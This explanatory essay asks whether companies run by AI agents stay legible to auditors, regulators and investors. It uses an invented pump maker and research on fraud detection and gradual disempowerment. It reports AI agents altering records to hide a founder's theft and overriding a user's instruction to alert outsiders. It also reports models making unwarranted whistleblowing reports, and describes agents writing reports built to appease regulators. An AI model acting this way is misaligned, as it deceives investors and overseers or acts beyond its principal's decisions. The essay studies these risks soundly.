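# Legibility of automated firms to auditors, regulators and investors

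## What does it mean for a company run by AI to be legible?

An automated firm is a company in which AI systems make and carry out most operating decisions, with few or no human employees. It is legible to the extent that outsiders can find out what it is doing and why, accurately enough to act on it. These outsiders are mainly auditors, who check a company's accounts, regulators, who enforce the rules on what it must publish, and investors, who decide whether to put money into it. They seldom see a company at work, so they depend on its accounts, its audit and its public filings. The rules for all of these developed around companies in which clerks recorded the sales, managers approved them, accountants checked the totals and shareholders read the result. AI systems can now do some of each job. It is an open question whether human oversight could survive if they did all of it, and the answer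 depends partly on what outsiders need to see.

### Degrees of automation

Companies automate by degrees, as the invented example of Pellworth illustrates. Pellworth sells industrial pumps, takes in $400 million a year and earns about $20 million before tax. Its shares trade in New York, and it once had 600 office staff. Its first AI systems drafted documents such as quotations, which a salesperson requested, corrected and sent. Pellworth then brought in AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. For a year or so the agents only made recommendations. Then managers let them act within fixed rules, such as reordering a valve whenever stock fell below 200. After that the agents handled purchasing, pricing and customer credit on their own judgement and asked a person only about unusual cases.

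Agents now settle the unusual cases too. They also keep the books, prepare the accounts and draw up the yearly strategy, which the board usually approves without changes. Seven people remain: five directors, a chief executive and a finance chief, whose signatures the law requires on Pellworth's filings. Pellworth became an automated firm around the time agents took over purchasing, pricing and credit, well before they worked on strategy.

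The law professor Frank Fagan argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to events nobody foresaw. Once a decision is computable, the owners can give a machine the rule instead. Reordering valves is computable, but dropping a supplier over rumours about its relations with its workforce, which is close to one of Fagan's examples, is much less so. Fagan says every corporation today still relies on managerial discretion because of decisions like this. Agents built on language models can handle more of these decisions, since they can read the rumours and weigh them.

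### How automated companies are now

Inside some large companies, AI already does nearly all of one kind of work. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, has automated a great deal of work but is not an automated firm. In October 2026 it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Infobae reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic still had 5,300 employees at the end of that month, up from 940 at the end of 2024. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of the company's own use of Claude,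 at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly wage bill (excluding stock-based pay) since April 2026.

In the same month, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a wider survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth on the subject. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, as Legal 500 noted in *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents.

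Most of the agents are near the bottom of Pellworth's ladder. In DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the full respondents used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy (the categories overlap). At most 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within the coming year. Finance is closely supervised, so a software start-up with ten staff may well have given its agents more autonomy.

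The best-documented businesses run almost entirely by AI agents are small experiments. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop to run, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the stock and the interior design and hired two people, while the founders handled the lease and some of the permits. After four months the shop, Andon Market, had three human staff and was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. One of the founders took the experiment as proof that businesses should not give AI full control. Andon Labs also gave a second agent, Mona, a budget and full authority to operate a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed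 an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Descriptions of companies run entirely by AI are only conjecture so far. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Copies of a single AI chief executive replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and each copy reviews code, answers customers and negotiates with the same aims as the original. A central AI absorbs what the copies learn, partly by exchanging internal numerical states with them instead of sentences. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Most of the essay is about their advantages, but Patel makes one large exception. The AIs running the firm would suddenly know everything about it, while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

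### Facts, reasons and someone answerable

The term "legibility" in this sense comes from James C. Scott. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made their populations easier to administer by introducing family names, censuses, uniform languages and standard units of measurement. These replaced varied local customs with things officials could record and compare. Scott was mainly worried that this simplification also wiped out local differences and expertise that people relied on.

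Company accounts simplify in the same way. They reduce a year of haggling, breakdowns and late deliveries to a few pages of figures in a standard layout, which lets a stranger compare Pellworth with other pump sellers. So publishing more does not necessarily make a company more legible. If Pellworth posted every message its agents exchanged, perhaps millions a day, few outsiders would understand the company any better.

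An outsider may want the facts, the reasons behind them or someone answerable for them, and a company can supply one without the others. Suppose Pellworth gives a dairy 120 days to pay for pumps instead of the usual 30. The contract establishes that fact, but the reason is harder to establish. The dairy may be a valued customer, or the agents may be padding this year's sales with orders from buyers who will never pay. If the sale was a sham, the investors who lost money will also want someone they can sue.

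Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Entrepreneur reports that Luna had responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". A court could quickly establish that the worker was late. To decide whether lateness was the real reason for the dismissal, it would need the messages that led up to it, including the reminder. Andon Labs studies Luna's messages because the shop is an experiment, but an ordinary company might not keep them.

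A company also cannot pass on reasons that it does not have. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For the systems they had bought, most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

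Andon Labs is answerable for Andon Market. It formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when needed, as SFist reported in *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Fagan describes the opposite case, an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running and its accounts could still be flawless, but the tax authorities would have nobody to bill.

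### One sale, from ledger to investor

Patel's "roughly nothing" understates what shareholders get today, as a single sale shows. On 30 December Pellworth ships 40 pumps to the dairy at $3,000 each, for a total of $120,000. The pumps cost Pellworth $84,000. An agent records the sale in the ledger, the running record of every transaction. It enters the sale twice, as bookkeepers have done for centuries, adding $120,000 both to sales and to the amount customers owe. A second pair of entries moves the pumps' $84,000 from stock to costs. Profit has risen by $36,000, although no cash has arrived.

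The entry must first pass Pellworth's internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. One control blocks any invoice that does not match the order and the shipping record on quantity and price. Another requires two approvals before a customer can owe more than $100,000. When Pellworth had staff, the two approvers had different bosses, and each risked their own career. Approvals from two agents running on the same model may not provide two independent checks.

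At the end of the year, Pellworth adds up the ledger into financial statements, which show its income and costs, what it owns and owes, and where its cash went. The dairy's order is no longer shown separately, only as part of $400 million in sales. Preparing the statements takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Pellworth has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, and an estimate that is too optimistic raises reported profit just as a false invoice does.

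An independent accounting firm then audits the statements to see whether they follow the accounting rules and give a fair picture. The auditor tests whether the controls work and checks some of the sales against evidence that Pellworth did not produce itself, such as the carrier's delivery note, a letter from the dairy confirming what it owes, and the bank's record of the payment. The auditor also asks managers to explain whatever looks odd. The shipping date matters because, if the pumps left on 2 January, the $120,000 belongs in the following year's sales. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An auditor who is not satisfied can make an exception for one item, reject the accounts as a whole, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. To do this work, the auditor needs intact records, sources outside the company and people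 inside it who can answer questions.

Pellworth then files the statements and the opinion with the SEC in its annual report, with the figures labelled in a format called XBRL so that software can read them. SEC staff review filings and can open investigations, but they do not redo the accounts. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus warns that neither the SEC nor any other regulatory body has passed judgment on its accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. SEC staff need reports in a common form so that an odd company stands out among thousands, records good enough to reconstruct a decision years later, and someone to charge if a law was broken.

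An investor needs totals that are accurate to within a tolerable margin, arrive in time to act on and can be compared with other companies' totals. They also need to know enough of management's thinking to guess how next year will go. The auditor vouches for only part of this information. Infobae pointed out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" when it gave its 90% figure, and the company acknowledged in the filing that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has checked them. This is not unusual, because an audit opinion covers the financial statements, and much of what a company tells investors about how it works is outside them.

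### Materiality and reasonable assurance

Hardly any company of Pellworth's size has error-free accounts, and the auditor looks only for material misstatements. A misstatement is an error or deliberate falsehood in the accounts, and it is material if its size or kind would change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax, which is $1 million for Pellworth. By that measure, a mistake over the dairy's order, worth $36,000 of profit, is too small to matter. But thirty such mistakes in the same direction would add up to $1.08 million, so auditors test to a lower figure than the one they start from.

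Whether an error matters depends on more than its size. Suppose Pellworth's bank can demand its loan back if profit falls below $20 million, and the true profit is $19.98 million. If the pumps left on 2 January but Pellworth books the sale in December, the extra $36,000 lifts profit to $20.016 million and hides a breach that an investor would want to know about.

Even for misstatements above the materiality threshold, the auditor offers only reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. This is partly because auditors check samples. Suppose Pellworth issues 100,000 invoices a year and 200 of them are false, at $5,000 each, for a total of $1 million in invented sales. An auditor who draws 60 invoices at random has about an 11% chance of picking at least one false invoice (1 − 0.998⁶⁰). Auditors improve those odds by targeting entries that are large, unusual or close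 to the year end, and software can compare every invoice with its shipping record. Estimates also limit certainty, because nobody knows in January which customers will have defaulted by June.

Forgery is harder to deal with than either. Auditors can't detect it by comparing two records if the same source fabricated both. They guard against this by gathering evidence from outside the company and questioning the people inside it, though Pellworth has only seven people left.

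## Why might auditors and regulators lose sight of such companies?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a story he calls the "production web" to argue that audits and other outside checks could stop working. The story, told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), ends with human extinction, but auditors and regulators lose track of the companies long before that, and a reader can accept the early part without the ending.

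### The production web

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers soon find they can let it run their staff directly. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. One company adapts it to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, the workers at most of the leading companies are replaced by software and robots and given very generous retirement packages.

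The most automated companies also start to trade mainly with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join up with manufacturers that can make almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside companies. Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, and explain that fast companies trade with each other because they can close deals sooner that way.

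Pellworth still sells to dairies, so it is not part of such a web. If it were, it might sell its pumps to an automated builder, for a factory that makes parts for an automated mine. The auditor could still gather evidence from outside Pellworth, which is the main defence against forgery, but that defence would be weaker because AI systems would have produced all of the evidence.

For a long time nothing looks wrong, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Each company seems to be maximising production, but its real objectives are encoded in a large, opaque set of numbers produced by training. Directors cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawyers cannot make a case against them either, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them,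 they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

### With and without the banks

Critch wrote several versions of the scenario, and two of them differ on how regulators lose track of the companies. In version 1a, waiting for banks slows the companies down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Without payments in ordinary money, regulators have no paper trail to follow and learn little from audits.

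In version 1c, the banks remain, and some automate to handle the flow of payments. Regulators sensibly demand more regular and detailed reports from the companies and their banks on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But the companies take their business to countries with looser rules, and those countries boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Directors end up just as unsure as in version 1a, and governments find they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war.

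Version 1c is therefore a prediction that mandated reporting will fail because countries stop requiring it. Critch does not say that the reports are false or that nobody can understand them, and a better-designed report would not stop countries from dropping the requirement.

Critch deliberately varies the story between versions. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and the outcome is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off for a while or someone else takes the lead. In the story, competition leads to the same outcome despite such differences. This makes the argument hard to refute, because anyone who shows that digital currencies leave good records still has to answer version 1c. Supporting the argument also requires evidence about competition in general, for which Critch offers illustrations.

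### Four claims in one story

The story combines claims about speed, records, appeasement and competition between countries. Any of them could be true without the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Machines can act too fast for people to follow. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and knocked more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, and note that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. US regulators used the exchanges' records to publish a reconstruction within five months. Auditors rarely watch a company in real time, since most of their work concerns past events, so speed is a bigger problem for a regulator who needs to stop something halfway through. Judging how serious the problem is would require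 knowing how long investigators take to reconstruct an automated firm's decisions, and how much damage the firm could do in the meantime.

The claim that records disappear is weakest in version 1a. A digital currency can leave a fuller trail than cash, and anyone can read the Bitcoin ledger. Linking an account to its owner is harder, as with Fagan's ownerless newsletter. Critch and Russell leave out the currencies in their retelling and say only that auditors lack "easily accessible human-legible paper trails". This is more plausible, because the records could all exist and a person might still be unable to follow them, as with the millions of messages between Pellworth's agents. Researchers could test this by planting false sales in the books of a business run by agents, giving auditors the complete records and counting how many of the false sales the auditors find.

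Critch's directors worry about appeasement in everything the companies do, and that worry extends to reports. AI systems sometimes learn to please their grader, and an agent that learned from regulators' reactions might write whatever report satisfied them. The report could still be accurate if regulators checked it well enough that only accuracy satisfied them. Regulators can test this by comparing reports with facts the company cannot influence, such as a supplier's electricity meter readings or an outsider's count of the pumps in a warehouse. If the errors cluster where nobody normally checks, the reports are probably meant to appease regulators.

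Competition between countries weakens disclosure rules only if companies can leave without losing their customers and investors. Pellworth could move its legal home abroad, but it must file with the SEC as long as its shares trade in New York. To avoid filing, it would also have to move its shares to a laxer exchange, and its investors would have to accept that. Critch acknowledges in the same post that countries and companies have sometimes raced to the top or the middle instead of the bottom. Governments also loosen disclosure rules for domestic reasons, so a looser rule is by itself weak evidence of competition between countries. The evidence would be stronger if automated firms moved to countries that required less disclosure and the countries they left then relaxed their own rules.

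### Would the AI chief executive just explain?

In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked why an aligned AI chief executive, meaning one that tries to do what the board wants, would not discuss the situation openly with the board. If the companies were heading for a catastrophe, such an AI would want the board's help in avoiding it. Christiano also asked how shareholders could lose out when every machine involved was working for them.

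Critch replied that the board itself would end its conversations with the AI. At first the AI would meet the directors regularly, and their comments would keep its decisions close to what they wanted. The directors would then notice that the meetings slowed the company down, and tell the AI to carry on without them. The AI might warn them that its decisions would suit them less well, but they would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all boards to slow down, but they would fail to agree to do so, and Critch hints that antitrust law is one reason.

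Christiano disagreed that this AI was aligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment because it kept the owners happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what they wanted. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, so their disagreement was partly about what "aligned" means.

Christiano's objection shows that automation alone need not leave a board uninformed. A board whose AI chief executive was honest and good at explaining things could know more about its company than any board does today. Christiano assumes the AI would be honest, but whether it would be is a separate problem. Critch's reply shows that a board could lose sight of its company without anyone lying to it, but not that competition would push boards that far.

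Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might come down to how much the meetings cost. That depends on what the board asks for. If Pellworth's directors had to approve every large sale, customers would wait and some would buy elsewhere. If the directors asked only for an explanation of last quarter's sales, the agents could keep selling while one of them answered. Competition should therefore threaten legibility, which requires only explanations, less than it threatens control, which requires permission. This advantage would shrink if the business became so complicated that directors needed weeks to follow the answer.

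Boards also do not have to agree among themselves. The law already requires every listed company to have an annual audit, so no board can gain an edge over its domestic rivals by skipping it. The pressure would therefore come mainly from competition between countries. One commenter argued that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown if they saw disaster coming. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

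### Institutions that no longer need people

Even a government that could impose audits on everyone might not want to, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an institution without it. The nearest example is a state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes, and such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

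When Pellworth had 600 office staff, a manager who wanted to invent sales needed some of them to cooperate. Agents might refuse too, but only if someone had trained them to. If automated firms paid most of a country's taxes, its government would also have a strong motive to accommodate them and a weaker one to inspect them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose out to companies that hand control to AI. They also expect AI labour to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely. They suggest laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from getting round such a law when it cuts further into their profits.

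The paper argues from history and economic theory, and its prediction about companies has not yet been tested directly. It proposes some useful measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. The Bank of England and FCA survey provides an early measure of something similar. Very few firms in the survey gave agents broad autonomy, which suggests that firms still largely depend on people, at least in British finance.

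Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes that Davidson called "very rough", criticised the argument. Davidson thought the convincing versions either needed misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding most of the power. Davidson argued that people would still own the capital and that AI systems could invest it for them. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leading companies and governments to coordinate. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

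This is a good reply for the owners, but it offers auditors and regulators much less. Davidson points out that an owner could stay competitive by letting AI systems make money with no oversight. Such an owner might grow rich while regulators and small shareholders learned almost nothing about the company, and might prefer to keep them uninformed.

Some of the disagreement is about coordination. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author wrote that even fully aligned AI representatives might not solve collective problems for the people they represent. They were unsure, and said it depended on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Researchers could study this on a small scale by having AI agents for rival companies negotiate a common reporting rule.

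*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without organised opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given how people have responded to past technologies. Company reporting supports this objection, since Congress tightened the rules on audits and internal controls in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. But those scandals were visible because the companies collapsed. An automated firm that stayed profitable while misleading everyone might provoke no reaction for years.

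Voters could also act before anything went wrong. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for corporations run by AI, answers the disempowerment argument by saying that voters could tax these companies, ban AI from critical sectors, or let a company grow only as it built up a record of trustworthiness. The last idea is attractive, but it would work only for companies that were already fairly legible, because a regulator would have to be able to read the record.

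Penalties may also lose their force. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions protecting a weaker party last only while the losses they impose on the stronger one are large compared with what it can produce. A $5 million fine would take a quarter of Pellworth's annual profit today. If automation raised that profit to $2 billion, the same fine would take 0.25%. Lawmakers can raise fines, but someone still has to detect the offence and collect the money. The paper concludes that if AI systems do that too, the question of whose interests they serve also applies to the enforcer.

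### Boards with nothing left to check

Fagan reaches a similar conclusion through a more optimistic argument. Suppose a company sells automated tax advice, and its software scans the tax code for changes. Today the board might have human specialists check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could meet their legal duties by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that it is up to date. Accountants, similarly, aren't expected to check a calculator's sums by hand. On this view, directors will need to do less oversight as machines overtake people at more tasks, including monitoring.

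In Critch's story, people stop checking even though they still need to, while Fagan expects them to stop because checking will have become unnecessary. An outside auditor would face much the same problem in both cases. Pellworth's finance chief could truthfully say that the agents estimated bad debts more accurately than any human, yet be unable to explain any of the figures in their estimate.

A calculator is also easier to trust than a tax program, because anyone can redo a sum and a calculator has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Directors who cannot follow the tax program's work have to judge it by results, such as how often the tax authority rejects its returns. This works when mistakes come to light, but it works badly for deliberate deception, because a machine can be more accurate than people on every test the board runs and still mislead the board elsewhere.

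Enriques and Zetzsche criticised the idea that technology would make boards redundant. They called it the "tech nirvana fallacy", the habit of comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible people. Their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2020) accepts that technology will give boards better information. But the technology does not remove conflicts of interest, so the key issue is whether the person who selects or controls it has one. If Pellworth's finance chief earns a bonus on reported profit and also chooses the agent that monitors the accounts, the agent's skill gives little assurance that the accounts are accurate.

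The law has not adopted Fagan's argument either, and Fagan notes that American corporations must have human directors. *The Board Monitoring Function*, which uses Australian law as an example, finds that AI could help with boards' shortages of time and information, but that individual directors would remain responsible. ECGI's *Rethinking Board Oversight* likewise proposes using AI to give directors better tools without replacing them. If Fagan is right about the economics and the law does not change, Pellworth's five directors will be responsible for work they have little practical reason to examine.

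Human boards never set a very high standard of oversight. Resnick (2026), writing on a University of Oxford law blog, argues that directors can owe their seats to the managers they are supposed to monitor, and that boards are built for "calibrated partiality" instead of neutrality. If so, a company might lose less than it seems to when its directors stop looking closely, but it would still lose people whom an auditor can question and a court can punish.

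People may also lose the skills to check these companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI makes work cheap, verifying it becomes the bottleneck, and the supply of human oversight does not grow to match. One cause is the loss of junior jobs where people learned those skills. An audit partner who can spot that Pellworth's December sales are odd probably spent years matching invoices to delivery notes, which software can now do.

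Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates this kind of decline in government institutions. In the simulation, people's capacity to contest AI decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to challenge a decision. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observed institutions, so they are poor guides to timing. The loss of junior audit work is easier to measure. Audit firms know how many trainees they hire and what those trainees do, and researchers could test whether auditors who trained alongside AI are worse at spotting a false sale when they work without it.

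## How is corporate fraud found today, and what would be missing in a firm without employees?

Outsiders miss a lot of fraud in companies run by people, so oversight of automated firms should be judged against that record, not against perfect oversight. When a fraud comes out, the person who exposes it often had no formal duty to look for it.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; Journal of Finance, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds came to light. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who triggered the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron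 Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

In about 30% of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the remaining 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

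Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas a lawyer or a short seller (an investor who bets that a share price will fall) has to look for it. But employees have little reason to speak up. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Financial rewards make employees more willing to report fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In a 2010 summary, Dyck and colleagues recommended extending these rewards to corporate fraud in general, and Congress created a similar scheme for securities fraud later that year.

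Tips matter even more in smaller cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases with a median loss of $104,000. Tips uncovered 43% of these cases, internal audit (a company's own checking staff) 15%, and external audit no more than 3%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

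The sample contains only cases that ACFE members investigated, so it leaves out every fraud that nobody noticed. About 90% of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. This partly explains why external auditors found so few, since a theft of $104,000 would be far below the $1 million at which an error becomes material for Pellworth.

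### How much nobody finds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers also examined the clients more closely. The clients had not expected this, so they could not have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

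The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more or less likely to cheat than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud they had committed. If both hold, the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud, and a simple division gives the share that normally comes to light:

share normally caught = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

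The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. For corrections to past accounts, excluding clerical errors, the figures imply a rate of about 14% for the former Andersen clients and 5% for the others, a ratio of 0.34. The ratio for frauds that auditors detected was 0.29, based on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

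The assumption that Andersen's clients cheated as often as other companies is fairly well supported. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct, they looked no worse than other companies in 1998–2000, and in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed fraud. The assumption that all the fraud at Andersen's former clients was exposed is surely too strong, but if the new auditors missed some of it, the share normally caught would be even lower than a third.

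In an average year, 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a detection rate of 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing one, whether or not it was ever caught. The detection rate for securities fraud specifically was higher, at 0.47, which would give about 7%. These figures are two decades old and mostly predate the reforms of 2002, so today's detection rate may be higher. Even so, an automated firm could be hard to inspect and still be no worse than the companies investors already own.

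### Pellworth without its staff

Suppose Pellworth's agents invent $5 million of pump sales. The table lists the main groups that exposed the 152 cases and how each would fare at Pellworth.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Do they need a person inside? | At Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes | Only the directors and two executives remain |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | No | Can still study filings and industry trends |
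| Financial analysts | about 14% | Partly | Fewer managers to question |
| Journalists | 13% | Often | Documents and customers, but hardly any inside sources |
| Industry regulators | 13% | No, if the records are usable | Can still demand records |
| Auditors | about 10% | Partly | Can test records, but have few people to question |
| SEC | 7% | Partly | Can demand records, but has few witnesses |

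The 17% share credited to employees is about 12% of all 216 cases. In the ACFE sample, employees' tips account for nearly a quarter of discoveries. Without employees, the share of discoveries lost could be smaller than these figures, because other people might have caught some of the frauds later. It could also be larger, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit.

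Customers and suppliers could still complain, but only about some frauds. A dairy would object to a bill for pumps it never ordered, but if the agents had made up the dairy too, there would be no customer to complain.

Pellworth might also lose the scrutiny that comes with new management. A new chief executive has good reason to blame any bad news on the last one. The nearest equivalent would be to have agents from a different developer go through the old books. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model would probably achieve less, since it may miss the same things. Holidays can also expose fraud, on a smaller scale, because whoever covers for a colleague sees that colleague's work. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs of fraud. Agents don't need holidays, so Pellworth might lose this check too.

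Most of the fraud in the ACFE sample would disappear in a company without employees, because there would be no employees to steal from it. False accounts could remain. They are the rarest and most expensive kind of fraud, with a median loss of $1 million, and the kind that investors most need someone to expose.

### Would AI agents report it?

Pellworth's agents read everything a clerk used to read, so they could supply the tips that employees would have given. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that this would probably work, because agents can search a company's files and messages, and developers could train them to investigate and to match their reports to the evidence. Developers have not yet tried to train models to do this well, so the existing experiments show what models do without such training.

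In October 2025, Anthropic released a tool that uses one AI system to test another in invented situations, many set in workplaces. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes tests of 14 models, some of which tried to blow the whistle. According to The Decoder, whether they did so depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and whether the company's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless.

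*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) measured how often AI models contact outsiders when they come across wrongdoing at a company. It gave 12 small or older models 64 sets of made-up company documents that revealed wrongdoing and 64 similar sets that did not. The models' only task was to summarise the documents and write internal logs, but they could also send emails and export or delete files. On average, they contacted outsiders such as regulators, journalists or the police in 13.0% of runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it. Gemma-3-12B did so in 43.4% of the runs with wrongdoing, while GPT-5-mini almost never did.

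Because most companies are honest, even a false alarm rate of 2.8% can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose 100 companies in 1,000 are committing fraud, in line with the 10% estimate. Agents with these average rates would report 13 of the guilty companies and 25 of the 900 honest ones, so about two-thirds of their reports would be wrong. Real frauds are also harder to spot than the ones in the test, where one document states outright that the company improperly recorded $847 million of revenue. The test therefore measures whether models will report a fraud more than whether they would notice one.

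In a simulated fraud, newer models often helped to hide the evidence. The scenario in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has a founder who is closing a start-up and asks an agent to tell investors that $180,000 is left to share out. The files show that the founder has moved $35,000 to a personal account and that the company's lawyer has not approved the figure. The founder then asks the agent to tidy up the records. In 119 of 260 runs (20 for each of 13 models), the agent created or changed a record in a way that could hide the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did so, while DeepSeek V4 did so every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs, but in another it alerted the lawyer and then warned investors not to rely on the figure, even though the founder had told it to stop.

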